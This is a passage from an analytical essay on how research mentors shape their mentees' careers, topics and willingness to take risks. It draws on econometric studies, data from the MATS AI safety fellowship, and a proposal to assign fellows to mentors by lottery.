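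He compared how students' outcomes changed in departments that lost professors with how they changed elsewhere over the same years. This comparison removes the effects of permanent differences between departments, such as Göttingen's long-standing appeal to talented students, as well as changes that affected the whole country. It assumes that outcomes in the two groups of departments would have changed in parallel without the dismissals. Most of the students had enrolled before 1933, which limits how far the best of them could have avoided the damaged departments, although transfers between universities were common. Leaving out Jewish students, who faced persecution themselves, didn't change the results.

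| Outcome | Average student | Effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in faculty quality |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Had any lifetime citations | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Number of lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

These effects are large and hard to reconcile with the idea that good departments merely attract good students. They don't directly contradict van Ours and Ridder, who looked at whether students finished and the record of each student's own supervisor. Waldinger measured the quality of the whole department, including the people who taught the courses and could recommend a student for a job.

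Some evidence suggests that the individual supervisor mattered too. *A lesson from history* (Times Higher Education, 2010) reports that the dismissals did the most harm to the careers of students whose supervisors had been highly cited. But a student who loses a supervisor partway through also loses time and an advocate, so part of that harm may come from the disruption rather than from losing the supervisor's teaching. Studies of doctoral students whose supervisors were replaced have the same problem.

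*Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger's companion study, used the same dismissals to study established professors. The quality of their local colleagues made no difference to their productivity, though the quality of their co-authors did. Waldinger's explanation is that young researchers depend more on the people around them because they don't yet have professional networks elsewhere. Fellows are young researchers too, so they are probably more open to influence than their mentors are. But the German students typically spent about three years on a thesis, and Waldinger measured how successful they became, not what they worked on. A study of topics would have to check whether students moved towards the subjects of the professors who stayed.

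### Traits that nobody chose by

Without a lottery or an expulsion, a researcher can still look for traits that played no part in the choice of mentor. For example, a biologist might join a laboratory because it studies the right protein in the right city, and only later find out that its head files a lot of patents. If the biologist then starts filing patents too, selection is a less likely explanation than it would be for a shared interest in the protein.

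Liu, Stuart and Azoulay (2017), in *Social Influence Given (Partially) Deliberate Matching*, applied this idea to biomedical scientists and their postdoctoral advisers. They used career data and oral histories in which scientists described how they had come to work with someone. The two main reasons the scientists gave were geography and scientific focus, and they hardly mentioned an adviser's interest in patents. Yet postdocs whose advisers patented were more likely to patent later. Liu and colleagues regard this as a career *imprint*, an effect of early training on how someone works that persists after the training ends.

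Scientific focus can still create a false link between advisers' patenting and postdocs' patenting, because some fields produce more patentable work than others. Liu and colleagues dealt with this partly by weighting. If 80 of 100 postdocs in antibody research have an adviser who patents, but only 20 of 100 in evolutionary biology do, a simple comparison would mostly set antibody researchers against evolutionary biologists. Weighting counts each postdoc as 1 divided by the probability, in their field, of having the kind of adviser they had. An antibody researcher with a patenting adviser counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 people, and one without as 1/0.2 = 5. After the same calculation for evolutionary biology, the groups with and without patenting advisers each contain an equal mix of the two fields, so any remaining difference in patenting can't come from the field.

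This works only for differences that the researcher has measured. A postdoc who always wanted to start a company might choose a commercially minded adviser for that reason but give a more scholarly one in an interview. Liu and colleagues used another statistical method to allow for such hidden preferences and got a similar result. A lottery would still give stronger evidence, because it would balance those preferences without anyone having to know about them. Comparisons between the students of future prizewinners and those of similar scientists depend on the same sort of assumption.

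The method can't separate a mentor's influence from selection when it comes to research topics, because people chose mentors partly by scientific focus. This is the main problem with applying it to AI safety. It works for patenting because patenting was incidental to that choice. Among fellows, it might work for habits that streams don't advertise, such as publishing negative results or posting rough findings early. If one mentor's former fellows reliably did these things more than a similar mentor's, they probably picked up the habit during the fellowship.

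### Why a coauthor isn't the same as a mentor

A careful design doesn't help if the researcher has identified the wrong people as mentors. West Point knew which officer mentored which cadet, but large publication databases don't record who trained whom, so researchers may be tempted to infer mentorship from coauthorship.

AlShebli, Makovi and Rahwan suggested in *Nature Communications* that women might have more impact as scientists if men mentored them. As they explain in their *Retraction Note* (2020), they counted a senior researcher as a junior one's mentor if the two worked in the same discipline at the same institution and had co-written a paper with no more than 20 authors. They measured the quality of mentorship by the senior researcher's citations and connections. According to Retraction Watch's *Nature Communications retracts much-criticized paper on mentorship* (2020), critics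 objected almost at once. The journal added a warning two days after publication and retracted the paper about a month later.

Three independent experts agreed with the critics that coauthorship was a poor measure of mentorship, and added that nobody had validated the measure of mentorship quality. AlShebli and colleagues had supported their approach with a survey of researchers, but they accepted the retraction. They maintain that their findings still hold for coauthorship. That may be right, but how often people are cited after writing with someone isn't evidence of whether that person gave them good advice. Senior coauthors may bring fame or equipment to a paper without teaching anyone, and citation bias could make papers with male coauthors look more successful.

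The same rule would work poorly in AI safety. It would miss many fellows, because fellows often work at a different institution from their mentor, and some never publish with them. Where a paper does exist, its senior authors might include a company researcher who arranged access to a model and spoke to the fellow twice. Programmes already have records of who supervised whom, and these are a much better starting point.

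### How streams select fellows

Those records would identify mentors, but selection would remain a problem because MATS and its applicants sort by topic well before any research begins.

For the summer 2026 cohort, even the general score for empirical applicants depended on how relevant their experience was to the streams they had applied to. According to MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, research skills made up 50% of this score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. MATS then multiplied the research part by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant, by 0.85 if it was adjacent, and by 0.6 if it was distant. Someone with 80 on every part would get 80 overall with directly relevant experience and 64 with distant experience. Since the score helped decide who went forward to the streams, MATS favoured people whose past work already resembled that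 of their prospective mentors. This is a form of assortative matching, though a sensible way to fill a 12-week project.

MATS found that, when choosing fellows, interpretability streams gave a lot of weight to mathematics and research skills, while streams on control and oversight favoured software engineering and soft skills. Streams that test models' capabilities weighted most attributes about evenly but, if anything, counted soft skills against applicants. Individual streams varied a lot within these groups. If former interpretability fellows write more mathematical papers than former control fellows, selection alone may explain the difference.

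Many fellows have also worked with people in the field before they meet their mentor. In MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*, 32 of 86 fellows in one cohort had a reference from someone at an AI safety organisation. Of all the types of reference, these best predicted whether a stream would rank an applicant. They did not help predict mentors' later ratings once MATS accounted for reviewers' scores, although that test covered only 59 fellows. A fellow who seems to have learned to think like an AI safety researcher during the programme may have learned this earlier, from the person who wrote the reference.

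Applications are much worse at predicting how well fellows will do. MATS measured how much of the variation in mentors' ratings it could predict from the application:

| MATS cohort | Fellows | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 57 | 8% |
| 8.0 | 67 | 34% |
| 9.0 | 55 | 26% |

MATS summarises this as less than 25%, but that figure is closer to the average (23%) than to an upper limit, since two of its three cohorts exceed it. The shares probably vary partly because cohort 7.0 had no scores from central reviewers. The samples are also so small that, with the seven or more features MATS used for the later cohorts, random numbers would be expected to explain 11% to 13% of the variance. The true shares are therefore probably lower.

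The other three-quarters can't be credited to mentors on this evidence. MATS suggests that fit with the mentor and the project explains much of it, which is plausible, but the regression would leave the same gap if some mentors simply rated more strictly than others. The data also include only people who were admitted. MATS found that a standard coding test predicted admission well in three cohorts (AUC 0.70 to 0.78) but had almost no relationship with mentors' ratings, possibly because nearly everyone admitted was already good enough at coding that further differences didn't matter. A rating also measures how highly a mentor thinks of a fellow, not whether the fellow has come to think like the mentor.

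### A lottery between mentors

A programme could measure mentors' influence much more directly by assigning fellows to mentors at random when neither side has a strong preference. Suppose two fellows, Ana and Ben, each rank streams X and Y about equally, and the mentors of both streams would be about equally happy with either fellow. The programme could flip a coin to decide which of them joins X and which joins Y, and nobody would end up with a match they had ranked much lower.

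The lottery would do little harm to the quality of matches if mentors can't rank strong applicants precisely. MATS describes fine-grained ranking within the top fifth as "largely guesswork". The matching process would need only a small change, because the programme already collects rankings from both sides. Staff would look for suitable pairs after everyone had submitted their rankings, so that no one could get into or avoid the lottery by guessing who else was eligible.

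Before the coin flip, each fellow would say what they most want to work on and rate a common list of research problems. The mentors would rate the same list. Fellows would repeat the exercise at the end of the programme and again one and three years later, when the programme would also record their jobs and the topics of any papers written without the mentor. The ratings would pick up differences in reasoning that topic overlap misses.

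If the coin came up heads, the score for the pair would be

(Ana's similarity to X − Ana's similarity to Y) + (Ben's similarity to Y − Ben's similarity to X)

With invented similarities of 0.7 and 0.5 for Ana, and 0.6 and 0.6 for Ben, the score is 0.2 + 0 = 0.2, or 0.1 per fellow. If mentors have no lasting influence, scores will average out to zero over many pairs, however alike the fellows and mentors were at the start. If X's subject becomes fashionable and both fellows drift towards it equally, the drift raises Ana's part of the score and lowers Ben's by the same amount, so the comparison avoids the difficulty with popular Army branches at West Point. It should use the mentors' ratings and papers from before the programme, since otherwise a mentor who came to share a fellow's ideas would seem to have changed the fellow.

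Under standard assumptions, the programme would need about 31 fellows for an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of half a standard deviation, and about 87 for a shift of 0.3 standard deviations. If a quarter of a 120-person cohort were eligible, one cohort would be enough for the larger effect and three for the smaller one. The programme would have to follow everyone, including people who changed mentor or left research, and analyse them by the mentor they were assigned by coin toss. Dropping those who left could reintroduce selection, because a fellow might leave because they disliked the mentor's agenda.

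Fellows who are torn between two mentors may have weaker views than most, and so be easier to influence. Their two preferred mentors will also often have similar agendas, which leaves less of a difference to detect. A lottery between two interpretability mentors might show whether a fellow picks up one person's standards of evidence rather than another's, but it couldn't show whether a different mentor would have turned the same fellow towards policy. Nor could it measure the effect of the fellowship as a whole, since everyone in the lottery gets a mentor. That requires comparing fellows with applicants who didn't get in, as researchers have done for a training programme at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

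## Do mentees keep their mentors' topics?

A mentee can take at least four things from a mentor: a topic, a method, a standard for what counts as a good result, and a view of which problems matter. A mentee can keep any of these without the others. Suppose a mentor studies deception by training *probes*, small classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether it is lying. She doesn't trust a probe until it detects kinds of lies that weren't in its training data. She works on deception because she thinks a model that could fool its testers would make every other safety test unreliable.

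One of her former fellows has dropped her topic but kept her method and her standard. He now uses probes to study how models store medical facts, and still tests them on unfamiliar data. Another still publishes on deception because employers know her for it, though she no longer thinks it matters much. Topic overlap would be low for the first fellow and high for the second, and would misrepresent what the mentor passed on in both cases.

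Most large studies of mentorship measure topics because publication databases hold titles, abstracts and references, which show a paper's topic far more clearly than its author's reasons for writing it. Patenting, which Liu and colleagues studied, is a rare example of something else that mentees seem to pick up.

### How a topic passes on

Mentors pass on their topics most directly by assigning projects. These become a newcomer's first papers, and scientists tend to stay near where they started. Jia, Wang and Szymanski traced the interests of 14,715 physicists in *Quantifying patterns of research interest evolution* (2017). According to *Advancing the Science of Science* (2017), a press release from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, few of the physicists moved away from their original focus. Those who did moved gradually, and their new interests tended to include favourite topics from earlier.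 These findings are about physicists' own past work, not their mentors'. But if mentors often choose the first topic, this inertia could keep many mentees near it for decades, even if their mentors never persuaded them that it was important.

Shared tools and data make the next project on the same topic easier. A biologist who leaves a laboratory may lose its equipment, but a former fellow can often keep using a mentor's public code. Because everyone else can use it too, public code gives a fellow more reason to stay with the subject than with a particular mentor. A fellow who relied on a company's private models loses access to them on leaving, and may have to change topic for that reason alone.

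Funding can determine a mentee's topic before the mentee has much say, and it doesn't have to come from a supervisor's grant. 4gravitons' *Most Academics Don't Choose Their Specialty* (2026), an essay by a former scientist who now works as a journalist, describes doctoral students in Europe applying for projects that each come with their own funding. When people applied for postdocs, the writer recalls, interest in the specific topic was "at best a distant third" behind being qualified enough and having useful contacts. This is one person's account, but it describes how someone could keep a topic without liking it.

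Skill and reputation build up with each paper. *Search strategies along the academic lifecycle* proposes that scientists' work narrows before it widens. As their reputation in an area grows, more people want to collaborate with them there, and their work in that area may become self-sustaining. They branch out later, when they have less reputation left to gain and a new area is less risky.

Zeng and colleagues found a pattern that fits this in *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (2019): the most productive tenth of scientists switched topics less than average during the first 12 years of their careers and more after that. Staying on the same topics may not have made them productive, since Zeng and colleagues point out that people may switch because their research is going badly. Staying close to a mentor's research is also associated with better early funding among US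 biomedical scientists, according to *Advisor–Advisee Research Overlap and Its Implications for Scientists' Early-Career Performance*.

Asking scientists why they work on a topic may not show which of these routes mattered. For example, a former fellow who says curiosity kept her on a topic may have had only one job offer. Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy (2025), in *Research topic choice*, reviewed research on whether scientists choose topics to maximise their rewards or are led by their social surroundings, identities and past work. They found gaps in that research, including how hard it is to enter or switch topics and the discrepancy between the motives scientists report and what they do.

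### Taking up a mentor's side topics

In *Exaptation*, Xing, Sun and colleagues (2024) followed mentees' topics over whole careers. In evolutionary biology, an exaptation is a feature that evolved for one function and later served another. The researchers suspected that mentees similarly learn their mentor's subject first and then reuse that knowledge elsewhere.

Xing and colleagues combined the Academic Family Tree with OpenAlex, a publication database, for chemistry, neuroscience and physics between 1960 and 2021. In the abstract they mention over 500,000 mentees, but in the text they describe about half a million mentor–mentee pairs and 80,000 scientists, each with at least 20 papers, so there must be far fewer separate mentees. To compare strategies over full careers, they kept only mentees who first published before 1990.

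For each pair, they drew a network of all the papers by either person, linking two papers if any later paper cited both. An algorithm then grouped closely linked papers into clusters, and a cluster of at least ten papers counted as a topic. The mentor's *primary* topics were those with more than the median share of the mentor's papers. The mentor's other topics were *secondary*, and a topic was *new* if only the mentee had published on it.

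Most mentees in the top 20% by citations worked on some of their mentor's topics and some new ones. Working only on new topics was the least common pattern, both for them and for mentees in general. For about ten years, the average mentee received similar numbers of citations from the mentor's primary and secondary topics. After that, the secondary topics brought more citations than the primary ones, and by about 20 years new topics did too. Mentees who eventually surpassed their mentor concentrated on secondary topics from the start.

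Mentees seem to keep their mentors' topics, but they do best on their mentors' less central ones. One likely reason is that a mentor has usually already done much of the obvious work on a primary topic. Xing and colleagues also mention that some mentors don't let mentees take projects with them when they leave.

The method may exaggerate the pattern. Suppose a student brings her own subject to the laboratory, writes two papers on it with her supervisor, and then works on it for 20 years. Because the network covers both careers and assigns joint papers to both people, her subject would probably count as one of her supervisor's secondary topics, and she would appear to have inherited it. The definition of primary topics also partly explains why about 37% of mentees earned more citations than their mentor on secondary topics but fewer on primary ones, while only 1% did the reverse. Primary topics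 are the ones on which the mentor wrote most.

Xing and colleagues also examined how a mentee's distance from the mentor's work relates to the mentee's total citations. They counted the links on the shortest path from each of the mentee's papers to each of the mentor's, and took the average, *L*. If each person had two papers and the four paths had 1, 2, 2 and 3 links, *L* would be 8/4 = 2. They then fitted a curve of the form

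mentee's citation impact = *a* + *bL* − *cL*² + controls

where *b* and *c* are positive. Impact rises until *L* reaches *b*/2*c* and falls after that, which makes an inverted U. The curve appeared in all three sciences, even after Xing and colleagues allowed for career length, the mentee's early output and the mentor's own citations. Mentees at a moderate distance from their mentor had the most citations.

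The falling half of the curve is less convincing. A paper has links only if later papers cite it alongside others, and when no path connects two papers, the method gives them the longest distance in that network. Rarely cited papers will therefore tend to look distant, so low impact could explain some of the distance. The regression also includes only mentees with careers of at least 30 years, so it misses people who moved far from their mentor's work and then left science, as Xing and colleagues acknowledge. Including them might move the peak closer to the mentor.

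Results for papers coauthored with the mentor were also mixed. In chemistry and neuroscience, these papers were associated with higher impact if they came in the mentee's first five years of publishing and with lower impact if they came later. In physics, even the early ones were associated with lower impact. A fellow's paper with a mentor usually falls within those first five years, but it is a single paper, whereas these mentees had at least 20 papers.

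### Dissertations far from the supervisor's work

In *Reproduction of Scientists*, Woo and Shibayama (2026) started from the dissertation, which a supervisor can influence directly. They linked US dissertations from 1991 to 2015 to publication records for 17,010 mentors and 78,102 mentees. They call a mentor and all the mentor's doctoral students an academic family.

Woo and Shibayama's main measure is *exploration*, or how much mentors let mentees work on topics far from the mentors' own. They compare each dissertation's title and abstract with the titles of papers the mentor published in the 11 years ending with the dissertation year. The distance between the dissertation and a paper is 1 minus their cosine similarity. They take each mentee's median distance, leaving out papers the mentor wrote with mentees, and then average these medians across the mentor's family of mentees. If a mentor's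 three students had medians of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the family would score 0.7, which is also the average in the data.

All three students get a score of 0.7 in the main analysis, including the one who stayed closest to the mentor's topic. Woo and Shibayama therefore repeated the analysis using each mentee's own distance. The word "allow" is also an interpretation, since a distant dissertation might reflect a relaxed supervisor, a stubborn student or an unusual grant.

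According to the abstract, exploration lowers mentees' productivity and shortens their careers on average. Both effects are tiny. Mentees in families one standard deviation more exploratory published about 1% fewer papers than others with careers of the same length, and they stopped publishing at a 0.8% higher rate, though the difference in rates was not statistically significant. When the measure was the mentees' own distance, they published about 2% fewer papers and stopped publishing at a 1.1% higher rate, and the difference in rates was barely significant.

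The effects were larger than these averages when a supervisor had few students. For supervisors with only two students, the regression coefficients imply that each standard deviation of exploration went with about 7% fewer papers and a 7% higher rate of leaving. Both effects disappear at around nine students. Woo and Shibayama suggest that students who share a supervisor with few others benefit from close supervision, but only if they work on topics similar to the supervisor's.

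The link between exploration and leaving also varied with the speed of the field, which Woo and Shibayama measured by how quickly new phrases replaced old ones in paper titles. In very slow fields, two standard deviations below average, exploration was associated with about a 5% higher rate of leaving. In very fast fields, it was associated with about a 3% lower rate, perhaps because new areas were creating jobs.

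The clearest result for mentees is that those from more exploratory families covered a wider range of topics over their careers, with a coefficient more than 16 times its standard error. Woo and Shibayama measured range as the distance between a mentee's two most dissimilar papers, adjusted for how many papers the mentee wrote. They interpret the result as a lasting effect of exploration during the PhD.

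That is plausible, but a wide range doesn't show distance from the mentor, since someone could publish on five subjects and still return to the supervisor's every year. The range also appears to include papers from the PhD itself, so part of the "lasting" effect may already exist by graduation. And students with broad interests are more likely both to choose an unusual dissertation and to move between topics afterwards, whatever the supervisor does.

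Mentors have their own reason to keep students near their topics. Mentors with more exploratory families published fewer papers over their careers, and this relationship was much stronger than the one between exploration and mentees' output. Woo and Shibayama think joint work probably explains this, since a student working near the supervisor's topic is more likely to coauthor papers with them.

### The cost of moving away

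A mentee who later leaves the mentor's topic may produce work with less impact. In *The pivot penalty in research*, a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Hill and colleagues studied millions of papers and patents. They scored each paper by how much the journals it cites differ from those its author's earlier papers cited, from 0 for the same journals in the same proportions to 1 for entirely different journals. Papers with higher scores tended to have less impact. This penalty appeared in nearly every field and at every career stage, and had grown over five decades.

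In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a reviewer of an earlier version praised the data but thought the benefits of pivoting were under-explored, and suggested that the timing of rewards might explain part of the penalty. Timing matters because a scientist's first paper in a new area is often the weakest they will write there. Tao Jia and colleagues analysed more than 14,000 physics authors and found that those who entered a new field and stayed there were likely to write papers more highly cited than their earlier work, according to Physics Today's *the impact of switching research fields*. This is compatible with a pivot penalty, since people whose first attempts failed may have gone back to their old field and so wouldn't count among those who stayed.

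Specialising also seems to help most early in a career. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* compares researchers with themselves at different times. A one-standard-deviation increase in specialisation went with about 26% more citations per paper, and the gain shrank as careers went on. A young biomedical researcher therefore has a good reason to stay on a topic, even one that somebody else picked.

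### What carries over to a fellow

The pivot penalty can't be calculated for a fellow who has never published, because there are no earlier papers to compare with. For a fellow with a doctorate in physics, the large pivot was probably joining AI safety, and a later move from interpretability to control would be small in comparison.

A fellow also loses less practice by changing topic than a PhD graduate does. A five-year PhD at 40 hours a week, with two weeks off a year, takes 10,000 hours, while the main phase of MATS takes 480. Changing topic after the main phase therefore wastes at most about a twentieth as much practice, and probably less, since running experiments on language models is useful for many agendas. A fellow who takes a full 12-month extension will have worked about 2,500 hours, and so could lose more practice by switching.

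Of the ways mentors' topics pass to mentees, reputation probably carries over best from PhDs to fellowships. A scientist with 30 papers can publish one on a new subject without changing what people know them for, but a fellow's only paper may be most of the public evidence of what they can do. An organisation working on the same question can judge that paper more easily and has more use for its author, and the mentor may already work there. A fellow in that situation seems quite likely to take a first job on the mentor's topic, whether or not they came to agree that it was important.

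Woo and Shibayama's results give conflicting predictions for AI safety. The field moves fast, which in their data favours exploration, but many mentors have supervised only a few fellows, which counts against it. They didn't test the two conditions together. They also treated anyone who stopped publishing as having left, which would misclassify a former fellow doing unpublished safety work at a company.

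It is still unclear whether former fellows stay on their mentors' agendas. MATS's totals for fellows' papers and citations don't show this, and neither does the share of fellows who take jobs in AI safety, because those jobs can be on any agenda.

A programme could use its own records to find out whether its fellows keep their mentors' topics. *Measuring researcher independence using bibliometric data* describes a suitable method, designed for academics. An analyst collects the papers of a researcher and their former supervisor, including joint papers and the supervisor's work from the decade before the researcher's PhD. The analyst then checks whether the researcher's later papers fall outside the areas where the supervisor has been active. Because many fellows publish little, a programme would also have to read their blog posts and ask them what they are working on.

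A count of fellows who kept their mentors' topics would need a baseline. If 60% of former interpretability fellows were still doing interpretability two years later, that would be weak evidence of inheritance if 50% of fellows from other streams had moved into it by then. Some of the 10-point difference would be due to selection. To learn whether fellows had also kept the mentor's view, someone would have to ask them why the topic matters and what result would make them drop it.

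## How supervisors pass on a willingness to take risks

A former mentee who has moved to a new topic may still choose projects the way their mentor did, for instance by preferring a long shot to a project that is almost sure to work. A study of doctoral students in Sweden suggests that supervisors pass this willingness to take risks on to their students, and that the students keep it when they change topics.

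### What makes a project risky

*Research risk* is the chance that a project yields nothing usable, for example because a bug leaves the result unclear when a fellow's programme ends. A clear negative result counts as usable, because other researchers can act on convincing evidence that, say, a lie detector fails on unfamiliar kinds of lies.

Risk is different from novelty, which is how far a project departs from earlier work. Franzoni and Stephan (2021), in *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science*, argue that a new line of research is not always riskier than an old one. They describe the immunologist James Allison, who took a risk by continuing to develop a treatment that frees the immune system to attack cancer when clinicians doubted the approach and drug companies had no interest. His work led to an approved drug and a share of a Nobel Prize. Archaeologists who dig at a newly identified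 site, by contrast, are sure to find something, although they don't know what or how important it will be.

In *Measuring risk in science*, Yin, Wu and Shibayama (2023) separated risk from novelty. They used the text of papers to estimate the probability that an attempt to combine two pieces of existing knowledge would fail. Their estimates correlated with scientists' own assessments of risk but diverged from measures of novelty.

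Ambition is how much a success would be worth. In finance, risk and reward tend to go together because prices adjust, but Franzoni and Stephan point out that science has no such mechanism. A project with a 20% chance of a result worth 10 units is worth 2 on average. If the result is worth only 3 units, the average is 0.6, and a dull project with a 90% chance of producing 1 unit is better, with an average of 0.9. Yin and colleagues found that riskier work tended to receive fewer citations later, so a mentor who taught people only to take more risks might be doing them a disservice.

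Ethics boards use "risk" to mean the possibility of harm. Franzoni and Stephan note that most failed research does no damage and leaves knowledge unchanged. In AI safety, a successful project may cause harm. A fellow trying to find a way around a model's safeguards may be very likely to succeed, so the research risk is low, but publishing the method could help people misuse the model.

### Risk-taking among Swedish PhD students

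Shibayama, Mattsson and Broström (2026), in *Risk in science*, compared PhD students in the life sciences in Sweden with their supervisors. They surveyed 1,223 students in medical science programmes at seven universities, according to Briefly's *PhD students' taste for risk mirrors their supervisors'*, a summary of a *Nature* news report. They asked students how likely they would be to take part in each of two projects: a safe one certain to produce a paper in a middling journal, and a risky one with a lower chance of success but a better chance of reaching a prestigious journal.

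That question mixes risk with ambition, since the risky project also offers the bigger reward. A hypothetical choice also has no consequences for the person making it. Shibayama and colleagues therefore also used the publication histories of students and supervisors to estimate how risky their projects had been. Publications show what people actually worked on, but they mostly leave out projects that failed completely, which matter most for measuring risk.

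Shibayama and colleagues found a significant association between students' risk-taking and their supervisors', and attribute about 25% of the variance among students to differences among supervisors. If that share comes from a simple regression, the correlation is about 0.5. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, a student whose supervisor takes more risks than average would then have a two-in-three chance of also taking more risks than average, compared with one in two if there were no relationship. Funding conditions and students' previous work experience also made a difference.

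The link between supervisors' and students' risk-taking was stronger when supervisors mentored their students more often. It was weaker when students also had mentors outside their laboratory, according to Slashdot's *PhD Students' Taste For Risk Mirrors Their Supervisors'*, which quotes the same *Nature* report. The link persisted for 10 years, even after students had left the institution and switched topics, so a shared topic can't fully explain it.

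Two studies suggest that supervisors also pass on related traits. *Development of originality under inbreeding* reports that Japanese life scientists acquired originality, and the practices that go with it, from their PhD supervisors. This was more pronounced among those who had stayed at the institution that trained them. In *Mentorship and creativity*, Wang and Shibayama followed 685 PhD students of 143 life-science professors. The professors' creativity had no significant effect on the students' creativity during the PhD, but it had a positive effect later. If risk-taking also takes time to show, a programme that looked for it at the closing symposium could miss it.

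### What selection could still explain

Bold students may choose bold supervisors. Psychologists have found a general component of risk preference that stays fairly stable over time, according to the Max Planck Society's *Risk preference is a relatively stable personality trait*. A student who arrived bold would probably still be bold 10 years after leaving, whoever the supervisor was. The persistence is therefore much better evidence that boldness lasts than that the supervisor caused it.

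Shibayama and colleagues tried to account for selection with *propensity score matching*, which compares students whose recorded characteristics made them about equally likely to end up with a risk-taking supervisor. The results were consistent with the main analysis. But like the weighting in the patenting study, matching can't balance anything missing from the data, such as a student's impression in an interview that a laboratory was adventurous.

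Shibayama and colleagues' more persuasive test uses students whose supervisor was replaced by another. Two students might both start with a bold supervisor and finish with a cautious one, but one changes after a year and the other after three. If selection were the whole explanation, both should resemble the first supervisor about equally, because both chose that person. If supervisors shape their students, the one who stayed for three years should be more like the first supervisor and less like the second. They found this pattern. The longer the first supervisor had been in place, the stronger the link with that supervisor and the weaker the link with the replacement.

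Selection could explain some of the similarity between students and their first supervisors. Students who disagreed with a supervisor about risk may have left sooner, so those who stayed would have been more similar from the start. Students who change supervisors late may also have to accept whoever is available, while those who change early can look for a good match. Papers written with the first supervisor also make the two publication records look alike, and students probably accumulate more of these papers over time.

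Even so, supervisors probably do affect how much risk their students take, since frequent mentoring also strengthened the link. The 25% includes any effect of selection, so the supervisors' influence may well be smaller than that, although noise in the measurements would have lowered the figure. A fellow who leaves after 12 weeks is most like a student who lost their first supervisor very early, when the link was weakest.

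### How caution can spread without anyone choosing it

If students copy their supervisors' attitude to risk, a field's attitude will depend on which researchers train the most successful students. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor simulated this process, adapting an earlier model by Smaldino and McElreath. O'Connor (2019), in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, starts with 100 laboratories, each equally likely to be cautious or risk-taking. In every round, each laboratory attempts a project. Cautious laboratories succeed 80% of the time and earn 1 unit of credit, which stands for things like citations, prizes and reputation. Risk-taking laboratories succeed less often but earn more, between 2 and 20 units depending on the simulation. Each has its own success rate:

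success rate = max(0, *cx*² − 0.02)

Here *x* is a random number between 0 and 1, and *c* controls how often risky work succeeds. With *c* at 0.2, about a third of risk-taking laboratories never succeed, and the best possible laboratory succeeds 18% of the time.

After each round, the simulation draws a random sample of laboratories, often ten, and closes the oldest. It then draws another sample, and a student from the laboratory with the most accumulated credit in that sample founds a new laboratory. The student always keeps the supervisor's attitude to risk. Cautious students also keep the supervisor's success rate, since all cautious laboratories have the same one. Risk-taking students inherit the supervisor's success rate with probability *t*, and otherwise draw a new one at random.

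Suppose a risky success earns 7 units:

| Laboratory | Success rate | Credit for a success | Average credit per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 80% | 1 | 0.80 |
| Average risk-taking | 5% | 7 | 0.36 |
| Best possible risk-taking | 18% | 7 | 1.26 |

The best risk-taking laboratories earn the most credit, so their students often found new laboratories. If those students inherit the success rate, they also average up to 1.26 in credit per round and place students of their own. If they draw a new rate, they average 0.36, less than half of what a cautious rival earns, and the line tends to die out. In O'Connor's simulations with this payoff, risk-taking won more often as *t* rose, and caution mostly won when *t* was low.

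A big enough reward can make up for poor inheritance. When a risky success earned 10 units and students never inherited the success rate, risk-taking and caution won equally often, even though the average risk-taking laboratory earned only about 0.5 per round. More of the winners were also risk-takers when competition was so strong that only the very top laboratories could place students, because risk-takers' results varied more. This goes against the common view that competition for jobs makes science more cautious.

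O'Connor warns against reading too much into that result. The model leaves out young researchers who must quickly publish on their own to get a job, and nobody in it changes their behaviour in response to incentives. Its students also copy their supervisor's attitude perfectly, while the Swedish results suggest a much looser resemblance. O'Connor uses the model to show how caution could spread, but doesn't claim that it has done so in any particular field.

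In the model, willingness to take risks isn't enough by itself. Risky work survives if the rewards are very large or if mentees inherit some of the mentor's ability to make it succeed. Research taste, to the extent that a mentor can teach it, would raise *t*, and so would a reusable method. A fellow can apply a mentor's once-speculative technique to new AI models, but can't repeat a single lucky insight. A mentor who passes on enthusiasm for risky projects without the judgment to choose among them may produce fellows who try one, fail and leave the field.

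### Why fellowships favour safe projects

A fellow has time for far fewer failed projects than a doctoral student. If a risky project has a 30% chance of yielding something usable, a fellow who spends all 12 weeks on one has a 70% chance of leaving with nothing. A doctoral student who tries five such projects, one a year, has a 17% chance of finishing with nothing (0.7⁵), provided the failures are independent.

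Mentors often decide how much risk a fellow takes. In their review of MATS's summer 2023 cohort, Rocket, Gil and colleagues report that about a quarter of fellows had total control over their research direction, another quarter picked from a list or had a project assigned to them, and the rest were in between. A failed project would do little harm to a mentor with 30 papers, but the fellow doing the work may have no other research to show. Even a mentor who likes risk might therefore reasonably suggest something safer.

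Fellows also have to show progress before the programme ends. In summer 2023, 33 fellows applied for an extension and MATS accepted 25, mainly on the basis of their mentor's endorsement, the grade on their research plan and whether they had found outside funding. Rocket and colleagues acknowledge that fellows may be reluctant to tell mentors about problems because the mentors evaluate them, so MATS kept fellows' conversations with its support staff separate from evaluation. A risky project makes the problem worse, because a project that failed due to its risk can look much like one that failed because the fellow didn't work hard. A fellow who fears being misjudged in this way may hide a failing project from their mentor, the person most able to rescue it.

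Some selection happens even earlier. In winter 2023–24, Neel Nanda admitted 30 people to about a month of remote training that ended in a research sprint. Ten of them continued to the main phase, a decision based partly on the sprint. A sprint may be a good way to see how someone works, but it is too short for an idea that needs three months to produce a result to show its worth.

Publication is another source of pressure. At the end of the summer 2023 programme, 75% of fellows named their publication record as an obstacle to a successful career in the field. Rocket and colleagues report that the figure was still over 60% after the winter 2023–24 programme, although mentors thought 77% of the 56 fellows they evaluated could write a first-author paper for a top conference. These surveys are almost three years old, and the research phase in summer 2023 lasted only eight weeks, so current fellows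 may feel differently.

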